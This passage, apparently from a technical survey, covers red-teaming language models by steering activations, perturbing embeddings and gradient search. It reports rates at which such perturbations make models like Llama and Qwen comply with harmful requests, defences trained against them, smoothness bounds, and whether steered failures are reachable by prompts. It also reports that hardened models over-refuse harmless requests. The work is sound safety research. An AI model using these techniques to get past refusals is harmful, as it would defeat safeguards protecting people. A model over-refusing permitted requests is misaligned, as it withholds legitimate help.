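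The experiments moved points on the map instead of rewriting real prompts. A defence that could move a point by up to eight cells reduced the number of unsafe cells from 66 to 0, which is consistent with the theorem because such jumps aren't continuous. For the continuous defence, a related theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did. But this defence moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls, so it did little to make them safer.

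The measured value of L also depends on how full the map is. In an earlier run on the same model with only 9 filled cells, the steepest slope between any two was 11.44, compared with 23.63 in the later run. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the steepest slope a grid with this spacing can measure is about 25, so a slope of 23.63 means that the score changes by almost its full range between two neighbouring cells. The true surface could be steeper or could jump, and a finer grid might give a higher value.

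This difference greatly changes how many prompts a search would need. If the coordinates did determine the score, a prompt scoring 0 would rule out failures within a circle of radius 0.5/L around it. With L = 11.44, covering the square would take at least 167 such prompts. With L = 23.63, it would take at least 711, which is more than the number of cells.

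## Searching over token embeddings and activations inside a model

A tester who has a model's weights can change a vector inside the running model and read its answer, so they can test every point the search generates without a decoder.

### What the tester changes

Suppose Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request of 20 tokens. With 4,096 numbers per token embedding, the request enters the network as 81,920 numbers, and the tester can change any of them. Alternatively, the tester lets the model run up to a chosen layer and adds a perturbation δ to the activation h there:

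h′ = h + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A test point is now a perturbation δ, and the failure score f(δ) is the probability that a judge calls the answer harmful. At δ = 0 the model is unmodified and refuses. The tester can choose a separate perturbation for each of the 20 positions, which again gives 81,920 coordinates, or add the same steering vector at every position, which gives 4,096.

The limit ε keeps the search near activations that the model normally computes, since a large enough perturbation turns any answer into gibberish. Testers usually express ε as a fraction of the activation's length, because typical lengths differ between models and layers. The choice of norm also matters, because a limit of ε on each coordinate of a 4096-dimensional activation still allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to √4096 · ε = 64ε.

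In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. The cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If a push of length 1 in a particular direction ends the refusal, a random push typically needs a length of about 64 to move the activation as far in that direction.

### Gradients instead of bandits

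With all constants set to 1, a worst-case Lipschitz search over 4,096 coordinates takes 10⁴⁰⁹⁸ tests to reach an average regret of 0.1. Using gradients avoids most of this computation. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the slope of a score in all 4,096 coordinates at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Estimating the same slope from scores alone, one coordinate at a time, would take 4,097 runs. Projected gradient descent computes the slope at the current δ, takes a small step, shrinks δ if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) needed only 10 to 16 steps per search in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*.

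Gradient searches need a smooth score, and a judge's verdict isn't smooth. Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOReFT* that if a model always picks the most probable word, the score of its output is constant within regions of the search space and jumps between them. If the model samples its words, the expected score is continuous, but the tester sees only noisy results. Gradient searches therefore replace the verdict with a smooth quantity, such as the probability that the model gives its original refusal. A judge still has to read the final answers, because the model may only have switched to refusing in different words.

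A gradient search moves from its starting point to a nearby local optimum. If it finds no failure, another direction within the same limit may still produce one, so the search can't certify that a model is safe. It also doesn't map the failure regions or estimate a failure rate, because the points it visits are not sampled from a distribution that the tester chose. Testing random directions can at least estimate the rate.

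### How often random directions cause failures

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested 1,000 random steering vectors on 100 harmful requests from ten categories. They used three open-weight models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. The unmodified models complied with none of the requests. A language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. Across random pairs of request and vector, Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. The text gives no overall rate for Falcon.

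By the 3/p rule, 64 random pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure for Llama, as do 78 pairs for Qwen. Errors by the judge change the result little. People checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and found that 6 were safe. If that share holds overall, Llama's failure rate falls to 4.3% and the number of pairs needed rises to 68. However, some requests fail much less often than average, and finding a failure for a request that fails in only 1% of directions takes about 300 tests.

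Failures were also spread over many directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that 39% of the directions caused failures on at least five of the 100 requests for Llama, and 31% did for Qwen. If every pair of direction and request had the same independent chance of failing, these figures would be 49% and 33%. A few directions may be unusually harmful for Llama, but blocking them would not prevent most of the failures.

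These rates depend strongly on how the tester draws the perturbations. The original version of the paper reported harmful compliance of 2 to 27%. The revised version, which applied shorter vectors at a different depth, reports 1 to 13%, and Qwen's overall rate fell from 10% to 3.8%. Rates also vary widely by type of request. In the original version, Llama3-8B complied with 6% of requests for harmful expert advice and 27% of requests about malware.

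Some of the revised figures conflict. The text gives an overall rate of 4.6% where a caption gives 4.5 to 5.6%, and one test on a single request reached 18%, above the stated maximum of 13%. The largest conflict concerns steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into interpretable features. The text gives 353 as the number of features, out of 1,000, that broke at least five requests, while the caption gives 668. The original version also gives 668, so the caption may be out of date. If 353 is correct, features broke at least five requests slightly less often than Llama's random directions, of which 387 did. That fits poorly with the paper's claim that features cause more failures than random directions.

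Two other studies compared random with gradient-based perturbations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on 100 harmful requests, perturbing one layer at a time. It rescaled each perturbation to the length of the activation, whereas Jiang and colleagues allowed only 6% of that length. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with. For the last two models, it shows the layer with the most failures.

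| Model | Length of perturbation | Unmodified | Random | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 0% | at most 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 2% | at most 12% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6% | 13% | at most 12% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | very low | 45% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | very low | 41% | 82% |

Random perturbations 6% as long as the activation had little effect, as if the activation sat in a basin where small changes don't matter. Even the gradient search rarely broke two of the three models. Random perturbations as long as the activation broke more than 40% of requests, but perturbations that large are a poor test of a model's robustness to small changes.

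The rates that Gu and colleagues report for random perturbations of the 7B and 8B models are about ten times those of Korznikov and colleagues. Longer perturbations probably explain part of this, but the requests and judges also differed, and picking the worst layer after seeing the results raises the figure. Gu and colleagues also report that 89% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B failed for at least one layer. Each request had 28 chances to fail, one per layer, so an independent failure rate of about 8% per layer would be enough to reach 89%.

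### Searching for change instead of failure

All these tests look for one known kind of failure. In 2024, Mack and Turner proposed a search that uses no failure score. If g is the part of the network between a chosen layer and a later one, their method looks for the steering vector v that maximises

‖g(h + v) − g(h)‖, with ‖v‖ = R.

The search finds vectors that greatly change the model's later activations. Each new vector must be orthogonal to the earlier ones, so that the search doesn't return the same vector again. A person then reads the model's answers to see what has changed, which could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

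Mack and Turner found 32 such vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat, using one harmful request. Most only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fictional game, and two weakened its refusals more generally. Random vectors of the same length usually changed no more than the wording. But the search doesn't show whether 32 vectors cover all the important behaviours. It also favours vectors that cause large changes in later activations, so it could miss a harmful vector that barely affects them.

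Requiring vectors to be orthogonal also does not guarantee that they have different effects. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a 2024 post, started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code. Its author then searched for more vectors that produced the same activations later in the model, each orthogonal to all the previous ones. The model's activations have 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors shrank towards zero, and nearly all of the first 800 or so made the model write code.

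This bears on whether failures lie in a small part of the space. Orthogonal vectors are linearly independent, so no linear subspace with fewer than 800 dimensions contains 800 of them. A tester who searched only a few chosen directions would miss most of the vectors with this effect. The number of orthogonal vectors doesn't determine the region's covering dimension, because 800 isolated points have covering dimension 0. But if the expected score is continuous, any vector that scores above the threshold has a small 2,048-dimensional ball around it that also does, so the region has covering dimension 2,048.

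If failure regions have the same shape, one failure may be easy to find because so many directions lead to one. But mapping the regions would be impossible, because dividing each of 800 directions into two halves gives 2⁸⁰⁰ cells, or about 10²⁴¹.

The answer also depends on the length limit. The original vector had length 7, and the orthogonal ones had to be much longer to stop the model from refusing. When the author shortened some of them to length 7, the model refused as usual. With a limit of 7, the region might contain few of these directions, or only the original one. The post suggests that the longer vectors may simply push the model into states it never normally reaches, but also gives reasons to doubt this.

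The average of the first 20 orthogonal vectors had no coding effect either. This doesn't show that the region has gaps between the vectors, because the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 1/√20, or about 22%, as long as each one. Scaling the average up to the original length might restore the effect.

Refusals show a similar pattern. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) examines how many dimensions a subspace needs before a tester can reliably switch a behaviour on and off within it. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension is enough, but several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions do not capture all the ways of controlling them. Korznikov and colleagues compared their 30 most harmful features with a known direction that controls refusal and found an average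 cosine of only 0.027, so these features must cause failures by some means other than pushing along that direction.

### Training against latent perturbations

Developers can also use the perturbations to make models more robust. Gu and colleagues briefly trained the model further to give its original safe answer even when they added random perturbations to its most fragile layers. They then blended the retrained model with the original to preserve its general abilities. The table shows the share of held-out cases that failed at the most fragile layer, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

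| Model | Failures before | Failures after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 28% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 13% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 30% | 82% | 79% |

In all three models, a different layer became the most fragile, so a tester who checked only the previously most fragile layer would overestimate the improvement. The training and these tests also used the same kind of random perturbation, so the results don't show how well the models would resist a gradient search.

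Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, train against perturbations found by a search much like Mack and Turner's. It maximises downstream change for up to 512 directions at once. Let C be the matrix with one column per direction, giving the average change that direction causes in a later layer. The search maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. Two directions that cause the same change of length 1 score √2, or about 1.4, while two that cause orthogonal changes of length 1 score 2. The score is therefore higher when the directions have different effects. Mack and Turner instead required the vectors themselves to differ, and different vectors can have the same effect.

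Before this optimisation, random directions rarely stopped the model from refusing, but afterwards different directions led to different kinds of harmful answer, such as role-play or code. Chen and colleagues trained the model to refuse when perturbed in any of these directions, then tested it without perturbation on seven kinds of harmful prompt. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average harmfulness score fell from 29 to 4 out of 100. Training against a single direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer reduced it only to 10. Using the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as using all 512, which suggests that many of the others had overlapping effects.

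The trained models also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate rose from 6% to 12% for Qwen, from 10% to 20% for Llama 3 8B and from 1% to 4% for Mistral 7B. Extra caution could explain some of the gain in safety, but probably not all of it, since the rival methods made Qwen and Llama refuse even more harmless requests and produced less safe models on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search explores only local, linear directions, so a model can resist every direction used in training and still fail elsewhere.

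Training of this kind can make a model much more resistant to the perturbations covered in training. Jiang and colleagues tested five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the compliance rate of a version of Llama 3 8B with hardened internal representations stayed flat under every intervention. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a 6% push along a direction linked to harmful behaviour, compared with 8 after a random push of the same length.

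### Bayesian search with fewer coordinates

Bayesian optimisation becomes practical inside a model if the tester reduces thousands of coordinates to a few. Most such searches aim to improve a model's behaviour. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) fixes a set of steering vectors and uses a Gaussian process to choose how strongly to apply each one, with 400 queries per run. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) searches over the values of a few selected neurons. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a single vector and searches only for the best layer and strength, using up to 50 trials. It finds that, even in this small space, a general-purpose search uses many of its trials on layers with little chance of success.

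No bandit or Bayesian search for failures in activation space appears to have a published regret analysis. The closest work is by Agarwal and colleagues, who search for words and molecules rather than failures. Their method learns a 64-dimensional space from known examples, such as 3,072 words with definitions. Each point specifies a change to one activation, and the model writes a candidate answer with that change applied. The method uses a Gaussian process to choose the next point to test. In a game where the only feedback is how close a guess is to a hidden word, the method found hidden words absent from its training examples in 8 of 15 runs, compared with 3 for the best competing methods.

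They prove that with 95% probability, the best score among Q queries is at least

F* − R/Q − Δ · √(ln 20 / 2Q),

where F* is the highest expected score in the learned space, R is the cumulative regret and Δ is the range of possible scores. With 500 queries and scores from 0 to 1, the last term is only 0.055. But the theorem doesn't limit R. That takes a separate bound, which requires assumptions about smoothness. If the tester assumes only a Lipschitz condition and sets constants to 1, the worst-case average regret R/Q is 500^(−1/66), or 0.91. The guarantee is then that the best score found is no more than 0.96 below F*, which is almost no guarantee at all.

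F* covers only the learned space, so a failure search could also miss higher-scoring answers outside it. Agarwal and colleagues call the difference between F* and the best score of any possible answer the representational gap, and more queries can't reduce it. They can limit this gap if similar answers get similar scores and the training examples lie close to the best answer. A tester searching for an unknown failure can't check how close the examples are to it.

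## How smooth failure is in language models

The guarantees for text and activation searches assume that nearby test points get similar failure scores. Whether they do depends on the network, the metric that defines "nearby", and the judge and settings that produce the score.

### Lipschitz bounds for attention

Most language models are transformers, which use self-attention to pass information between tokens. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions available to it. A softmax function computes the weights from dot products with the vector at the current position, so that they are positive and add up to 1.

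Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. A simple example has three tokens, represented by the numbers x, R and −R. If all the learned weights are 1, the output for the first token is an average of the three numbers, weighted in proportion to e^(x²), e^(xR) and e^(−xR). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope of the output there is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, increasing x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 5.8, because the weight on R rises from one third to about two thirds.

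Real transformers avoid the unbounded case. Normalisation layers rescale each vector before attention, so its length stays below some radius R. For this case, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that a single attention head has

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where n is the number of tokens, V and A are matrices of learned weights, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows as √n with the length of the text and, for long vectors, as R². With ‖V‖ = 1, 100 tokens and ‖A‖R² = 100, which is at the low end for the older transformers BERT and GPT-2, the bound is about 3,500. Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs whose constants really do grow as √n, so no bound for all inputs can grow more slowly at these lengths.

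The usual Lipschitz bound for a whole network multiplies the bounds of its layers, so it quickly becomes enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the Lipschitz constant L throughout the training of transformers with 145 million parameters. With L below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, against 39% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had an upper bound on L of 10²⁶⁴.

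A bound of this size is finite but useless for a certificate. If the failure score had the same L and τ were 0.5, a test that scores 0 would certify only a ball of radius 0.5/10²⁶⁴ around the tested point. Different 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least about 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, so a model using them could not represent any other point in that ball, and the certificate would cover only the points already tested.

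The true L may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so ordinary text seems to stay far from the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues call their bound on the representational gap "loose by construction" because it relies on a worst-case Lipschitz constant.

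A large L weakens some theorems less than others. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how many input-output pairs a transformer can learn from a prompt of a given length. This limit depends on L only through its logarithm, whereas the number of tests needed for a certificate in a d-dimensional search grows as L^d.

### Stable regions and basins

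Bounds for all inputs don't show how a trained model behaves between two ordinary activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this by interpolation. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations a and b after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the first prompt again with a replaced by

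a + α(b − a),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

When the two prompts led to different next words, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The two activations appeared to lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues interpret to mean that both activations lay in the same region. The prompts in these examples differed only in their last word, so changing one word can move the activation across a boundary.

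The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. They also became sharper during training, and the curves were almost straight in untrained models. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. The jump was gentler when Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, so the smoothness of a search space depends on which layer the tester perturbs.

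Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied four newer models of about 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation along a circle, which keeps its length constant, and measured how much the output of later layers changed per degree. Activations from ordinary text sat in basins, where the output changed slowly. A barrier where the output changed quickly separated the basins of two unrelated activations.

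Finlayson and colleagues found two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along a direction known to control refusal. Activations from refusals lay in one and activations from compliant answers in the other. When they moved the activation for the first token of an answer into the refusal basin, the model refused a harmless question, and the activations for later tokens mostly stayed in that basin without further intervention. This evidence comes from maps of a few example requests, and the experiment moved the model towards refusal. Moving it towards compliance could be harder or easier.

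A larger experiment on 10,000 tokens of English text used basins to make the model switch to Chinese. Moving each activation to the slowest-changing point of the neighbouring basin left 6.6% of the predicted tokens in other scripts, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed push. The basins therefore help predict what the model will do, though they did only slightly better than a fixed push.

### Why flat regions are hard to search

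Flat regions are good for safety, but they make failures harder to find. Suppose that on a line from 0 to 1, the failure score is 1 between 0.60 and 0.65, and 0 elsewhere. Tests at 0.20, 0.40, 0.58 and 0.80 all return 0, and the slope is zero at all four points, so the tester can't tell that the third is only 0.02 away from a failure. The tester can only search by covering the line, which takes 20 evenly spaced tests to guarantee a hit, or about 60 random ones for a 95% chance.

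A steep but continuous edge is little better. Suppose that

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.6)/0.01)),

which rises from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0.6, with a maximum slope of 25. At x = 0.5 the failure probability is 0.000045, so a tester would see about one failure in 22,000 runs. Even at 0.56 it is one in 56. The score has a slope at every point, but yes-or-no verdicts are too noisy to reveal it until the search is almost at the edge.

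A tester who can read the model's probabilities may do better. In this example, the logarithm of the odds of failure rises at the same rate everywhere, so its slope points towards the failure even at x = 0.2. The signal is weaker in real stable regions. Janiak and colleagues tracked a similar quantity, the difference between the model's scores for two competing next words, and it also stayed almost flat before it jumped. The slight slope that remains may be why gradient searches inside models still find failures.

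### Distance between texts

A search over text relies on a sentence encoder to place texts with similar failure scores close together, but encoders learn to group texts by meaning. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tests a simple form of this assumption on answers instead of requests. It averages the embeddings of safe answers and ranks other answers by how close they are to this average. With explicit refusals excluded because they are easy to recognise, a safe answer ranked closer to the average than an unsafe one in 36 to 54% of random pairs, depending on the dataset and encoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

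The embeddings did contain some information about safety. The difference between the average safe and average unsafe answer gave a direction that ranked 58 to 80% of pairs correctly. Ordinary distance gives this direction no more weight than differences of topic or style, so a metric that gave it more weight might make failure scores smoother. But the tester would need examples of failures to find the direction, and a new kind of failure might lie along a different direction.

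Distance to a single average is a crude test, and a surrogate that compares each text with its nearest neighbours could do better. Lee and colleagues' search on embeddings found failures more often than random choice in all five of their text pools, which it could not have done if neighbouring texts had unrelated scores. Neighbouring texts therefore seem to have similar enough scores to guide a search, but this does not establish a limit on how much any two neighbours can differ.

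Small changes in wording can also change whether a model refuses. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 series models can appear robust when tested with one version of a request, yet stop refusing after minimal rephrasing. The effect depends on the task, as *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found in models that wrongly refuse harmless tasks. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama3-8B refused 55% of the time if the prompt left it free not to answer, and models generally refused less often if the prompt demanded an answer. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

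Negation should be an especially hard case, because adding the single word "not" can reverse what a request asks for. No one appears to have published measurements of how often negation flips a failure score while leaving the embedding nearly unchanged.

The same variation appears in the behaviour maps of Munshi and colleagues, who describe the surfaces as generally smooth but call GPT-OSS-20B's failure surface rough and fragmented. They report that small changes in a prompt's coordinates can flip that model between safe and unsafe answers.

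### Sampling, judges and model updates

Even if the underlying behaviour is smooth, the measured score may not be. When Larsen pooled all 20 runs of each request, across four temperatures, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The changes were concentrated in certain topics. The most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

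This pattern fits a surface with large flat areas, where the model always refuses, and a few slopes, where it sometimes does.

Two judge models agreed on 89% of the labels that both assigned. Most answers were clear refusals, which are easy to agree on, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.62, where 1 is perfect. If the judge treats two nearly identical answers differently, the failure score jumps even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

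The scoring formula can also add jumps. Munshi and colleagues give equal weight to the judges' votes and their average probability of harm, so with two judges, one changed vote would move the score by 0.25. Neighbouring cells on their map are 0.04 apart, so that change would produce a slope of 6.25 between them, close to the L of 6.75 reported for Llama-3-8B.

Whether a model fails on a request also depends on text outside the request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines how a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, affects both how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and how readily it refuses in general. The effect on general refusal was larger. All 13 models refused more readily under system prompts labelled "Refuse" than under those labelled "Answer". With the paper's average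 refusal thresholds and a typical ability to distinguish requests, the standard statistical model implies that switching from "Refuse" to "Answer" prompts raises compliance with harmful requests from about 18% to 26%. Changing the system prompt may therefore be enough to make a model fail on a request near the threshold.

A map can also go out of date. Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models with 3,000 queries each and compared which cells appeared on each map. For two versions of Anthropic's small model, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, 50% of the cells that appeared on at least one map were on both. For models from different companies, the figure was 53 to 69%. An update may change a map as much as switching to another company's model. But repeated searches of the same model also fill different cells, so without knowing the overlap between repeats, we can't tell how much of the difference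 comes from the update.

### Estimating L from a grid

A tester might hope to avoid all these difficulties by measuring L directly. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two tested points,

L̂ = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′).

With exact scores, this gives only a lower bound on L. On a grid with spacing 0.04, that bound cannot exceed 1/0.04 = 25, even if the true surface has a vertical jump.

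The next table compares such a jump with the continuous edge from the earlier example, whose true L is 25. Both lie midway between two grid points.

| Grid spacing | Tests to cover a square | Estimate for the continuous edge | Estimate for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 625 | 19.0 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 24.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 25.0 | 1,000 |

The two surfaces look much alike on the coarse grid, but as the grid gets finer, one estimate settles while the other keeps growing. An estimate from a single grid is therefore hard to interpret, and a tester should at least check whether it changes when the spacing is halved. Even a stable estimate cannot rule out a narrow patch that lies between the test points.

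Locating an edge first saves many tests. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) does this for robot controllers that turn random inputs into movements. It takes two inputs that produce different kinds of movement, tests 101 evenly spaced mixtures of them, and measures the slope where one kind gives way to the other. The steepest slope found this way is only a lower bound on L.

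Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, lists extreme value theory among the methods for estimating the Lipschitz constant L. This method uses the largest slopes in a sample to estimate the largest slope anywhere in the space. It can correct for ordinary undersampling, but it assumes that the steepest slopes follow the same statistical pattern as the rest, and slopes at the edge of a rare failure patch may not.

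Noise, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. Suppose the model fails in half of all runs everywhere, so the true L is 0, and the tester runs each point of the 25 × 25 grid 25 times. The averages of two neighbours then typically differ by about 0.14, which looks like a slope of 3.5. The largest difference among the grid's 1,200 neighbouring pairs would give an estimate of about 12. An estimate from noisy scores is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

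### Local and averaged smoothness

A search may not need a limit that holds everywhere. The zooming algorithm, for example, needs the Lipschitz condition only between one best point and every other point. Castin and colleagues' measurements also suggest that slopes increase more slowly with text length for typical inputs than in the worst case. They computed the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope at one input, for passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In most of their experiments, it grew roughly as n^(1/4) instead of the worst-case √n. At that rate, making a text 100 times as long makes the constant about 3 times as large, instead of 10 times. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n.

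These are slopes of single attention layers, not of failure scores, and a failure search targets unusual inputs. Local smoothness around ordinary text therefore gives some reason to trust a surrogate there, but less reason to trust it near a failure.

Stable regions could be used to define a different distance metric, one that treats activations in the same basin as close and activations on opposite sides of a barrier as far apart. Failure scores would probably change more gradually under this metric. A tester with the model's weights could measure the barriers without a judge by comparing the outputs of later layers. The metric would help most if each basin had roughly one failure score, but Finlayson and colleagues give too few examples of refusal to establish that.

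Averaging can guarantee smoothness outright. Suppose the tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x before each run, and maps the average score f̄(x). If f lies between 0 and 1, then f̄ satisfies a Lipschitz condition with

L = 1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ,

in any number of dimensions and even if f itself jumps. With σ = 0.1, L is 4, and the tester knows this before running a single test. Each run can use a fresh noisy copy of x, so the averaging needs no extra stage.

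The drawback of averaging is that it hides narrow failures. On a line with σ = 0.1, a patch of width 0.02 where the model always fails raises the average failure rate by at most 0.08. In ten dimensions with the same σ, a cube with sides of 0.1 where the model always fails raises it by at most 0.00007.

For text, the tester can instead average a request's failure score over its paraphrases. If two requests share 90% of their paraphrases, in the same proportions, their averages can differ by at most 0.1, however the model responds to each wording. The average shows which requests fail in many wordings, but it can be close to zero for a request that fails reliably in only one.

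## Whether a failure in activation space can be reached by any prompt

An activation is reachable if the unmodified model produces it on some prompt. A user of a chat service can rephrase a request but can't add a vector to the model's activations. Suppose a tester finds a steering vector that makes Llama 3.1 8B comply with a request it normally refuses. This matters to the chat service only if some text causes the same failure, either by producing the same activations or by leading to the same answer through different ones.

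### Why exact matches almost never exist

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰² different prompts of 20 tokens. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation at its last position, so these activations are separate points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce.

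Their proof extends an earlier result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. For two prompts s and s′, let

h(w) = ‖r(s; w) − r(s′; w)‖²,

where w stands for the model's weights and r for the activation at the last token. Every operation in the network is smooth enough to make h real-analytic, which means that its Taylor series reproduces it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights for which the two activations differ, so h isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability 1, and the paper proves that training by gradient descent preserves this.

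Mishra and colleagues replace r(s; w) with the steered activation and repeat the argument for three kinds of vector. The argument is hardly needed for a random vector. At the first edited position, an exact match requires the vector to equal the difference between two reachable activations. There are only countably many such differences, so a random draw misses them all.

Most testers instead compute the vector as the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. This case is harder to analyze because the same weights determine both the vector and the activations. If each set contained a single prompt, the vector could be exactly r(s′) − r(s), and adding it to r(s) would give r(s′), which the prompt s′ already produces. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set, with different lengths and no position where a whole set has the same token. Prompts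 to a chat model violate the last condition because they all begin with the same tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since a steered activation would still match a prompt's activation only by coincidence.

In the third case, the tester chooses the vector to force a match at one position. The match then almost surely disappears at the next position.

The theorems assume exact arithmetic. An activation made of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some must share an activation. Such collisions seem rare among ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in about 5 billion pairs, and the closest two activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.129 apart.

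### What an exact mismatch leaves open

The theorems rule out a prompt that matches a steered activation exactly, but not one that comes close. Similarly, if a line from 0 to 1 has a mark at every multiple of 0.01, a random point on the line almost never falls on a mark but is always within 0.005 of one. The theorems also apply to a vector that makes a model answer in German, even though a prompt can get a German answer by asking for one.

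In practice, a prompt only needs to come close enough to the steered activation to cause the same behaviour. Suppose the failure score depended only on the edited activation and had Lipschitz constant L. If the steered activation scored 0.9, every reachable activation within 0.4/L of it would score at least 0.5. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can come.

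Short prompts are too few to come close to most points in activation space. It takes at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ activations to put every point of a 4,096-dimensional ball within a tenth of the ball's radius of one of them. There are only 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, so their activations leave almost the whole ball uncovered. There are enough prompts of about 800 tokens to meet the minimum, so the count doesn't rule out a close match for long prompts. But their activations may still cluster in a small part of the space, far from the steered activation.

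The gaps exist because text is made of separate tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that a tester who can set the input embeddings freely can reach any activation in a standard transformer. A typical layer computes

g(x) = x + f(N(x)),

where N is a normalisation step that limits the length of its output. The term f(N(x)) therefore never exceeds some length M. For any target y, the function y − f(N(x)) maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some x in the ball satisfies x = y − f(N(x)), and then g(x) = y.

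The embeddings that the proof requires may be far from those of any real token, so a failure found by searching token embeddings, like one found by steering, may not be reachable by any prompt. The proof also gives no practical way to find these embeddings. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 15 vectors in front of a request and optimised them freely, but could not reproduce the steered answers.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

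Mishra and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, all trained for chat. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The first experiment used SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and then repeats this for each later position. For 20 tokens this takes at most 2.6 million trials, compared with 10¹⁰² for trying every possible prompt. Because rounding varies slightly between runs, Mishra and colleagues accepted a match if the best token's activation was about ten times closer to the target than the second best.

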